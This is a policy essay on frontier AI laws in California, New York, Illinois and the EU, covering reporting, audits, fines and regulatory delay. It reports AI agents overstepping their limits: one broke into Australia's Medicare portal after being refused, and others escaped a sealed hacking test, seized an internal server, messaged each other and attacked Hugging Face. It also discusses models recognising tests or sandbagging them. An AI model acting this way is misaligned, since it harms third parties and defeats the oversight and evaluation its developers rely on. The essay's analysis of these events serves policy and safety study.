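The new whistleblower protection covers employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and in Illinois also to the state's emergency agency, but neither state's law lists the press.

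Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give employees who use it monthly updates, and share the complaints with directors every quarter. California adds stronger remedies in court. If an employee shows that a disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. These protections probably have the strongest enforcement in SB 53, because employees can sue without waiting for the attorney general.

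### Audits

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the audit requirement is what distinguishes Illinois from the other two states. From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version.

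The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the related publication rules. It doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year. The audits may also come late. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and the first Illinois audit could still be under way at the end of 2028.

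An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030. A California State Assembly committee explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final version does not require audits, and New York also dropped its audit requirement.

Two 2026 California laws are meant to build an AI auditing industry. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the law explicitly does not require developers to get an audit before building or releasing a model. Their main incentive to get one is that an audit counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm. AB 1405 creates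 a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that it became law on the same day as SB 813. Both laws could make a later audit requirement easier to introduce.

### The size of the fines

New York's legislators originally set the maximum fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Illinois adopted the lower figures.

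The smallest company that can receive such a fine takes in $500 million a year, so $1 million is about 18 hours of its revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, and at that rate it takes in $3 million in less than five minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would have been about $10.5 billion for Alphabet, or 3,500 times the $3 million.

A company can commit several violations, and a lawsuit from a state attorney general could hurt its reputation more than the fine would. But a $3 million fine won't deter a company that expects to gain a large amount by releasing a model a month early.

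### Registration without a safety test

The New York and Illinois laws bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. This requirement resembles licensing, but the statement contains nothing about the model's safety, and the laws don't provide for officials to refuse it because a model is dangerous.

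The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year, plus the unpaid costs. The register currently serves mainly as a contact list for the state, but a legislature could later turn it into a licensing system by adding safety conditions.

### The EU's power over the market

The AI Act gives the European Commission much more power over developers. Developers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and protect the weights adequately, not just describe how they approach these tasks. The Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it considers this necessary and appropriate, it may then ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses can face the 3% fine.

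This is both a binding restriction and standing authority. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. Whether those powers protect people depends on how quickly the Commission is willing to act, especially against a model that millions of Europeans use at work.

The companies that signed the Code of Practice, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As with the American frameworks, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but here an outside authority can examine the model and disagree.

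The Commission can restrict a model's availability only in the EU market. A company in California can keep training a model that it has withdrawn from Europe, use it internally and sell it elsewhere. A recall also does little about weights that the developer has already published.

### The White House Accord and federal pre-emption

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor resembles the one Illinois requires and could start work sooner. But a company that dismissed its auditor under the accord would break no law, whereas in Illinois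 it would risk a fine.

Federal law could also weaken the state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the RAISE Act became law shortly after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating federal duties, the United States would lose the most enforceable part of its low-regret policies.

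The states have also prepared for a milder outcome, in which federal reporting rules exist alongside theirs. Each state lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's own rules if that standard is at least roughly as strict. New York would still get a copy of every report. California and Illinois can accept a federal system that sends them no reports, though Illinois requires the system to include independent audits.

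### Which harms each law could prevent by itself

SB 53 and the RAISE Act can directly prevent harm when they lead a company to keep the right promise, as in the example of the release without a biological-weapons filter. They can't prevent harm from dangers the company has missed or its framework permits. Illinois's audits could also expose poor security before someone steals the weights, but only from 2028. SB 813 and AB 1405 can't prevent harm until a developer hires an auditor and acts on the findings.

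The EU could prevent some misuse in Europe by keeping a model off the market or requiring better safeguards. It is less able to prevent an accident inside an American company that hasn't released the model.

That last case worries many people with short timelines, because AI systems can speed up AI research before any customer sees them. The three states do require large developers to send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the state in writing, while New York's office has to agree to the change. If a summary described a model that was already helping to build a more dangerous successor, none of these laws would let the official who read it order the company to stop.

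## Whether a report can lead to action in time

Suppose the official who reads that confidential summary did have the power to stop the company. An order would still depend on six steps:

1. **The developer notices that something has gone wrong.** This fails if nobody reads the logs, or if staff see an alarm and misjudge it.
2. **The developer reports it.** Lawyers may want the facts settled first, or the company may decide that the event falls outside the legal definition.
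3. **Officials understand the report.** It may reach the wrong office, or make a new kind of event look routine.
4. **Someone with authority decides what to do.** If no law gives anyone that authority, a legislature has to act first.
5. **The decision binds the developer.** A request may not, and neither may an order from a country where the company does little business.
6. **The developer complies.** It has to find and stop every running copy of the model.

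Each step adds delay and another chance of failure. If each of the six steps independently has a 90% chance of happening in time, the chance that all six do is about 53%. A developer can also skip the middle steps by noticing a problem and stopping on its own. Two incidents in 2026 show how long the steps can take.

### The Medicare portal

During an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools) to research public spending on medicine. An Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, refused some of the agent's requests. The agent broke in and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, and Australian ministers described the impact as minor.

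According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the break-in happened on June 18, OpenAI discovered it on August 11, and OpenAI notified the government on September 10. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia, 84 days in total. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the break-in during a review of past model activity that it had begun after a different incident.

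OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

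Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next through emails and text messages released by the government. OpenAI wrote at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency that runs the portal dealt with the message for almost 36 hours. The agency's security team confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of it until September 19.

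The agency had treated the event as a website security flaw. It rated the impact as low, and a briefing for the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. When the minister's office asked whether the AI Safety Institute was involved, the agency's security chief answered that the agency had first worked on verifying and fixing the problem. That order made sense for a software flaw, but it meant that the government's own AI specialists weren't told for nine days. The security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so officials who receive a report may have their own reasons to keep it quiet.

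By Australian dates, the portal closed 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the problem and another 29 to report it, and the government closed the portal 5 days later, so a much faster agency would have made little difference. The government could close its own website, but nobody had a clear power to restrict the agent. In November it was still uncertain whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*.

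### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, prompted OpenAI's review. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for material that would help them solve the test.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
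|---|---|---|
| Break-in | June 18 | July 11 to 13 |
| OpenAI notices | August 11 (day 54) | July 19 to 20 (days 8 to 9) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | September 10 (day 84) | July 20 (day 9) |
| The public hears | September 24 (day 98) | July 16 from Hugging Face (day 5), July 21 from OpenAI (day 10) |
| Investigation published | Recommendations only, November 10 (day 145) | August 26 (day 46) |

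This looks much faster, but the table leaves out the warnings OpenAI had before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission around May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised there was no need to stop it. A second alarm on July 5 led them to discover that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

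OpenAI had its first warning two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The company accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says the leaders responsible did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Responding sooner required someone to recognise what the data meant and be willing to interrupt the work, and more data would not have solved that problem.

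The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face published its first notice on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm on July 19 concerned OpenAI's internal systems and did not indicate a connection to the attack. The companies linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on July 20, when OpenAI found that the agents had held passwords that Hugging Face already knew were stolen.

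Hugging Face's early notice probably helped, because OpenAI knew whom to ask about the passwords. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the notice was incomplete, and Hugging Face added findings and corrected some details over the following two weeks. A company that waits until its account is final gives up the chance to get missing information from others.

Outside officials could hardly have helped contain the agents. On July 19, staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alarm. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines running the system. OpenAI was also slow to shut everything down, even though it wanted to stop. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but then found another version still running, which it shut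 down on July 29.

Detailed public accounts took longer. By late July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report and OpenAI had published seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI's 37-page report came out on August 26, together with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window excludes the alarms of June 27 and July 5, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions to carry on.

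### Deadlines that start at discovery

The delay between an event and a report has two parts, and the state laws limit only the second:

```
total delay = time to discover + time to report
```

If New York's 72-hour deadline had covered the Medicare break-in and run from August 11, Australia would have heard by August 14, which is day 57. California's 15 days would have run out on August 26, day 69. Even an instant report would have arrived on day 54. (In practice, neither law would have sent a report to Australia, and the break-in injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident.)

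If the deadline for reporting a problem starts when a company discovers it, companies also have an incentive not to look for problems. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said its review covered around 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. A competitor that never ran such a review would save the money and have nothing to report.

Starting the clock at the event would remove that reward, but a company that found a three-month-old incident would already be in breach and might prefer to stay silent. A better rule would probably require developers to keep logs of what their agents do, search them within a fixed period, and report what they find, with lower penalties for those who come forward. It could also cover near misses, since a regulator who had heard about the June 27 alarm might have asked why the test was still running.

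The Institute for Law & AI, a research group that advises governments, held an event on these failures in August. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its American policy work, called voluntary company reports insufficient (LawAI, 2026). He asked for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate, more insight into how companies use models internally, and a government response capability in place before the next major incident. The response capability would address the fourth step, which reporting deadlines cannot do.

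### How far AI moves while a law is on its way

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the growth during a delay is:

```
growth = 2^(delay / doubling time)
```

If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it will be 8 times as long by the time a rule is finished if the rule takes 12 months to make, and 64 times as long if it takes 24 months.

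Such delays are common even after a legislature has agreed on a text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. Illinois's audits begin around 18 months after the state enacted them, and the EU's enforcement powers over the most capable models began about two years after the AI Act. Most of California's SB 53 took effect much sooner, just over three months after it was signed. None of these periods includes the time spent drafting and debating the laws. American federal agencies usually also have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments, which adds time.

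The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is uncertain:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times |

The current rate of progress is uncertain. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had recently sped up by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate concerned benchmark scores, not task length, but applying it to a seven-month doubling time for task length would shorten the doubling time to between two and a half months and a little under five. The trend could also slow, and Naam doubts that the standard measurements carry over to messy real work.

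A system that handles tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. How well a rule holds up as AI improves depends on what the rule contains. A required test for one hacking skill may be worthless after two years, while a power to halt any model that officials find dangerous would apply equally well to a much stronger model.

Faster reporting is useful, but most of the lost time comes from governments not already having the authority to respond. By the same formula, at a four-month doubling time, the 84 days before Australia heard about the Medicare break-in correspond to growth of about 1.6 times. If an official with standing authority took another month to decide, the total would be about 1.9 times, compared with 8 to 64 times for a government that has to make a new law first.

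### Models that only the company uses

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agent in the Medicare portal was also internal and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. Rules that take effect when a model reaches customers would not have covered either one.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) explains why the gap between internal and public models could grow. A developer can give a model far more computing power to work through each problem, train a new model to reach the same answers without the extra computation, and repeat the process with the new model. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the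 method would work as well for general models. If it did, a company's best system could become much more capable without anyone outside the company knowing.

Ord suggests that if a company keeps its most advanced systems to itself, the most important consequence may be that transformative AI arrives sooner. People who can't try these systems would have little reason to support stronger rules for them, so he expects less regulation and a more abrupt shock when the company releases them. Officials also couldn't tell whether timelines were getting shorter, so they wouldn't know whether they needed emergency measures. He concludes that rules requiring developers to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans would be very valuable.

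The confidential summaries that the three states now require meet part of this need. They come about every three months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7 times between summaries. The summaries cover the risks the company has assessed, while Ord wants to know what its systems can do. Because they are confidential, they don't raise the public awareness that he thinks makes regulation possible.

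Running a model with extra computing power also creates a problem for the laws' thresholds. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in computing power during use counts for about 0.7 orders of magnitude in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and then run with 10,000 times the usual computing power would perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.8 operations. That figure is above the American threshold, but the developer would not have to report anything. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping well before that point, though companies were quickly finding better ones.

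The two incidents were discovered partly because the agents damaged or entered someone else's systems. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, which led to the review that uncovered the Medicare break-in. If a model misbehaves entirely within its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Testers can look for danger before anything happens, but a test is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In May, an OpenAI agent that was missing a file searched Hugging Face because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. In July, agents in several separate runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. The agents treated their situation as an exercise with answers somewhere, whether they worked that out themselves or their instructions gave it away.

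A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give its developer nothing to report, and one that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills would look safer than it was. The July agents did neither, and their bad behaviour during a test at least gave OpenAI evidence of a problem. But a good result from a model that can recognise tests is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and a rule that relies on such results could let a dangerous model through.

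One response is to compare test results with records of a model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs that it is being checked. Those records belong to the developer, so an outside tester who receives only a test version of the model can't make the comparison.

### What the disclosures changed

People who favour starting with modest rules can reply that the incidents of 2026 changed a great deal within weeks, even though nobody died. On July 25, four days after telling the public about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using the model responsible for most of it. At least one other company also paused work. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. In September it set itself a target of publishing new incidents within six business days if they are ready, or twelve if they need a minor investigation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told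 the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

By mid-September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also proposed a ban on superintelligence in the United States, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had proposed one in Britain, Common Dreams reported. Many people in the industry had backed an open letter asking the American government to lead an international effort to slow AI development. The incidents weren't the only cause, but the journalist Stephen Witt wrote that agents breaking out of their containers had convinced him, and many insiders, that the world needs a pause.

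Australia went furthest. Sixty-one days after OpenAI's email, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for large penalties, independent model checks and possibly a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

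These reactions show that information can change minds quickly, but they are weaker evidence that it produces binding rules quickly. The recommendations Australia accepted set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), and the government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027. Most governments would probably be slower, because an AI agent had attacked Australia's own website and its prime minister was personally involved. Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, expects governments to do nothing "until the AI starts killing people". Australia's plans are some evidence against his view, though they aren't yet law.

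Most of these reactions also required publicity. Voters, journalists and legislators could respond because Hugging Face, OpenAI and the Australian government told them what had happened. If the companies had reported the same events only through the confidential system in the American state laws, much of the pressure might never have arisen.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much more radical form of disclosure, total research transparency. It is central to the group's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China jointly regulate the most advanced AI. Everyone could see almost anything that a company's AI researchers can see, such as training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders could also run the same experiments as the company's researchers. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. Common Dreams reports that Kokotajlo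 wants a law requiring researchers to post information about training runs in a database that anyone can monitor in real time.

The difficulties of outside evaluation today may be the strongest argument for it. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes how METR prepared a recent report on the risks of losing control of AI. METR had to justify publishing each item by linking it to a specific risk. It couldn't ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trains its models, so it had little chance of finding dangers it hadn't already thought of. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When a wider circle of experts could discuss it, they raised many new considerations.

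Total transparency would let outsiders perform the first two steps of the chain. A rival's engineer or an academic could notice that agents were passing messages to one another and raise the alarm without waiting for OpenAI to recognise the problem or finish its investigation. Rules would also be easier to enforce, because people could check whether a company was following them. The blog adds that a developer would find it much harder to build secret loyalties into a system that governments or armies might rely on.

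Access to the records doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the right ones. OpenAI had all the logs of the Medicare break-in but took 54 days to find it, in a review covering billions of agent runs. Thousands of outsiders with their own AI tools might do better, but they would need a lot of computing power. Live records could also help attackers, since in July they would have contained working passwords and undisclosed software flaws. Someone would therefore have to decide what material to withhold.

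The blog's author, who likes the idea of total transparency, accepts that it would destroy most of the value of the companies' trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. If timelines are long, a country might regret that for decades. So a policy that only produces information can still be high-regret, and total transparency doesn't belong in the low-regret package.

The author expects a more limited system based on third-party audits and especially favors assessors who work inside the companies. An assessor at OpenAI on June 27 could have challenged the advice to let the test continue. But without the power to stop the test, the assessor would have had to persuade the same staff who had just decided that stopping was unnecessary.

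## The case for building up from modest measures

Defenders of modest rules argue that a government should start by gathering information and hiring people who can interpret it. They say this will help it write better restrictions when it needs them, and will have done little damage if it never does. They rarely claim that disclosure alone would stop a dangerous model. The fullest version of the argument comes from two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, who call their strategy radical optionality.

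### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how society can best handle them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
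- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government can't wait until the technology exists.

The uncertainty is a reason to wait before writing detailed restrictions, but preparation has a long lead time, so there is reason to start it now. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate.

The word "radical" refers to how much they would put into preparation. They think governments should commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. They would support a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because a small improvement in so large a transition would be worth many times what went into it. The only downside they worry about is slower innovation.

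If the stakes justify almost any public spending, they would seem to justify some delay to AI products too. Winter and Bullock answer that slowing AI down might not make anyone safer, because authoritarian countries would continue the research and powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Someone who thinks restrictions would reduce the danger overall has much less reason to support the spending while opposing the delay.

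### Much information, little power

Most of their recommendations would give governments more information. They want companies to publish what they safely can and report more sensitive details confidentially to a federal agency. They would protect whistleblowers who disclose a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. They would then add audits that check whether a company follows its safety policy and whether the policy is good enough. Illinois requires only the first of these checks.

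Such reporting can take very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. But the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on, which suggests that reporting duties need a statute to last.

Winter and Bullock also recommend giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, a permanent legal basis and more money. The center's British counterpart has roughly ten times as much funding. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and federal security standards that AI companies would have to meet to win government contracts.

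They recommend far fewer measures that would let officials act on what they learn. They do want agencies, not legislatures, to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because only the legislature can change its thresholds.

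Winter and Bullock also mention rules that take effect when a specified danger appears, but only as one example of flexible regulation. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They answer the objection that their plan hands regulators a hammer by saying that the measures they recommend are not "weighty substantive authorities".

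That answer eases the worry about abuse, but it means the plan does little to ensure that officials can stop a dangerous model. Of the three policies in the invented regret table, the plan is closer to the low-regret package alone, with better staff, than to the package plus standing authority to halt.

### California's reasons for disclosure and outside checks

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of AI policy. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) endorsed no particular bill and summed up their approach as "trust but verify".

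The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by 96 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late. Bommasani and colleagues respond that governments should adopt policies that produce evidence.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave major developers average scores of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. Bommasani and colleagues think companies could disclose much more with little harm to privacy, security or trade secrets, partly because they already produce much of the information for their own use.

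Disclosure can't reveal what a developer doesn't know, so they also want independent testing. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for flaws, many more than any company employs. They come from a wider range of backgrounds, which helps them find problems that a company's staff would miss, and they have less reason to please the developer. But companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of research, so testers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith testers, which more than 350 researchers and advocates had requested in an open letter.

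They also think incident reports could lead to action without a new AI law. A regulator that already oversees an industry might find it can deal with a reported problem under its existing powers. If no regulator can, legislators can at least see from the report where a power is missing.

Bommasani and colleagues say that transparency alone is not enough. Tobacco companies misled the public even when good evidence against smoking was available. The researchers therefore recommend independent verification and a concrete plan for how officials will use what companies disclose. Their case doesn't depend on long timelines, but the evidence is useful only if someone acts on it quickly. They note that Americans argued about seat belts for decades and that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

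### How early rules go wrong

The other half of the defence is that strict rules written too early can do harm. They may target the wrong problem. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act, which Congress passed in 1992 to regulate home taping and which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. A mistaken rule can also last a long time, because legislatures rarely revisit the laws they pass.

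Overly strict rules can kill people too. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept it from replacing dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution has probably shortened hundreds of thousands of lives. If they are right, the regret from overregulating was very large, but few people noticed it because nobody could name the victims.

Rules can also entrench the companies they regulate. Sarma and colleagues warn that large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than startups, and that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. The American state laws reduce this problem by placing most duties on large developers, but requiring strict testing of every powerful model could make it worse.

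A badly aimed proposal may also discredit later ones. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that specific proposals for governing superintelligence have been easy to misinterpret and have mostly turned out not to apply. He favors working now on AI's effects on jobs, countries' unequal access to AI, and governments' ability to understand it. Good decisions about superintelligence could then follow once human-level AI is widely used and people can see what comes next.

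Leicht says his argument doesn't suit anyone who expects a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves very quickly. He expects a gap, probably of years, between human-level AI and superintelligence. If AI systems are already speeding up AI research as much as METR's October assessment suggests, relying on that gap is risky.

The history of the internet shows that early restraint also has drawbacks. Winter and Bullock praise the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet, while Bommasani and colleagues treat the same period as a missed opportunity. Researchers had warned about weak computer security since the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was meant to count the machines on the network but infected 5–10% of them within a day. Policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the underlying design alone, and by the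 time the internet was commercial, the flaws were very hard to remove. Both accounts may well be right, because light regulation probably helped online businesses grow, and the network they depended on was insecure.

### Who decides when the evidence is clear?

Under radical optionality, governments regulate more strictly if it "becomes clear" that they need to. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several reasons to worry about that condition.

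Casper and colleagues criticize the demand that governments hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. Newsom made a version of this demand when he vetoed SB 1047. In an article with Bommasani as first author, 17 researchers also asked for strong evidence of risk before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article didn't list.

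Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to document and report what they do, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

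In 2023 Microsoft released the chatbot Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but published no report, so outside researchers never learned which decisions had caused the behaviour. If legislators had then rejected a law requiring such reports because there was too little evidence of danger, they would have helped keep that evidence scarce.

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute. The state laws have added several since.

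These measures may also reduce harm directly. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because opponents can use the documents in court. A legal duty to document risks would take away that choice. If courts could then compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors, a careless developer would have more to fear from a lawsuit.

This is a strong argument for passing the low-regret package quickly, but it weakens the case for leaving everything else until the evidence is clear. Casper and colleagues describe how industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change kept asking for more research. AI companies could do the same however much they disclose. A good safety record can also mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986 made engineers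 more willing to dismiss the warnings. With a danger such as losing control of an AI system, there might be no unmistakable evidence until the disaster happens.

### Preparing for everything or choosing a few risks

Winter and Bullock's fourth assumption, that institutions take years to build, is a problem for their own plan. They use it to argue for an early start, but Sarma and colleagues warned that under the shortest timelines even an early start may be too late. They write that most of their own research agenda wouldn't matter in that case because events would overtake it. They still recommend that safety and security policies assume the shorter plausible timelines, since being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building testing capacity too soon.

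Detailed restrictions might not last either. CFG's *The closing window for AI governance* describes how AI-accelerated research could make a regulatory framework obsolete within months of its introduction.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, instead responds to the lack of time by narrowing his goals. In late 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which it didn't get. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he now hopes at best to prevent 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that more time would have allowed. He would concentrate on the worst outcomes, such as an AI-designed disease that kills billions, an AI takeover or permanent global dictatorship. He accepts that this would only partly prevent other terrible things, including attacks that kill thousands or even millions.

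Auditing requires triage because there aren't enough qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies for every kind of risk. Brundage would cover a few dozen companies at most, and only a narrow set of risks. He worries that even the seventh most capable developer may not have good safeguards in time, and he has more or less given up on covering the seventieth. He runs AVERI, an organisation that works on auditing, so he has a stake in the idea.

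Radical optionality prepares a government for many possible futures, while triage prepares it for the few that would be worst. The broader approach seems better if the government has ten years to prepare, because nobody can be sure which risks will matter. But if it has only two years and tries to build every kind of capacity, it may finish none of it.

Even Brundage, who thinks SB 53 and the RAISE Act have fatal flaws, advises legislators to build on them. He also hopes for a federal compromise.

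### Why Anthropic moved beyond transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why his company supported transparency laws and why it now wants more. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already expected that AI might help people make biological weapons or might behave dangerously by itself, but didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed law might have forced companies to do pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, and that disclosure would let legislators write a better-targeted law later. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

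Amodei also gives the more political reason that few policymakers or companies would consider more than light regulation while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. He writes that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

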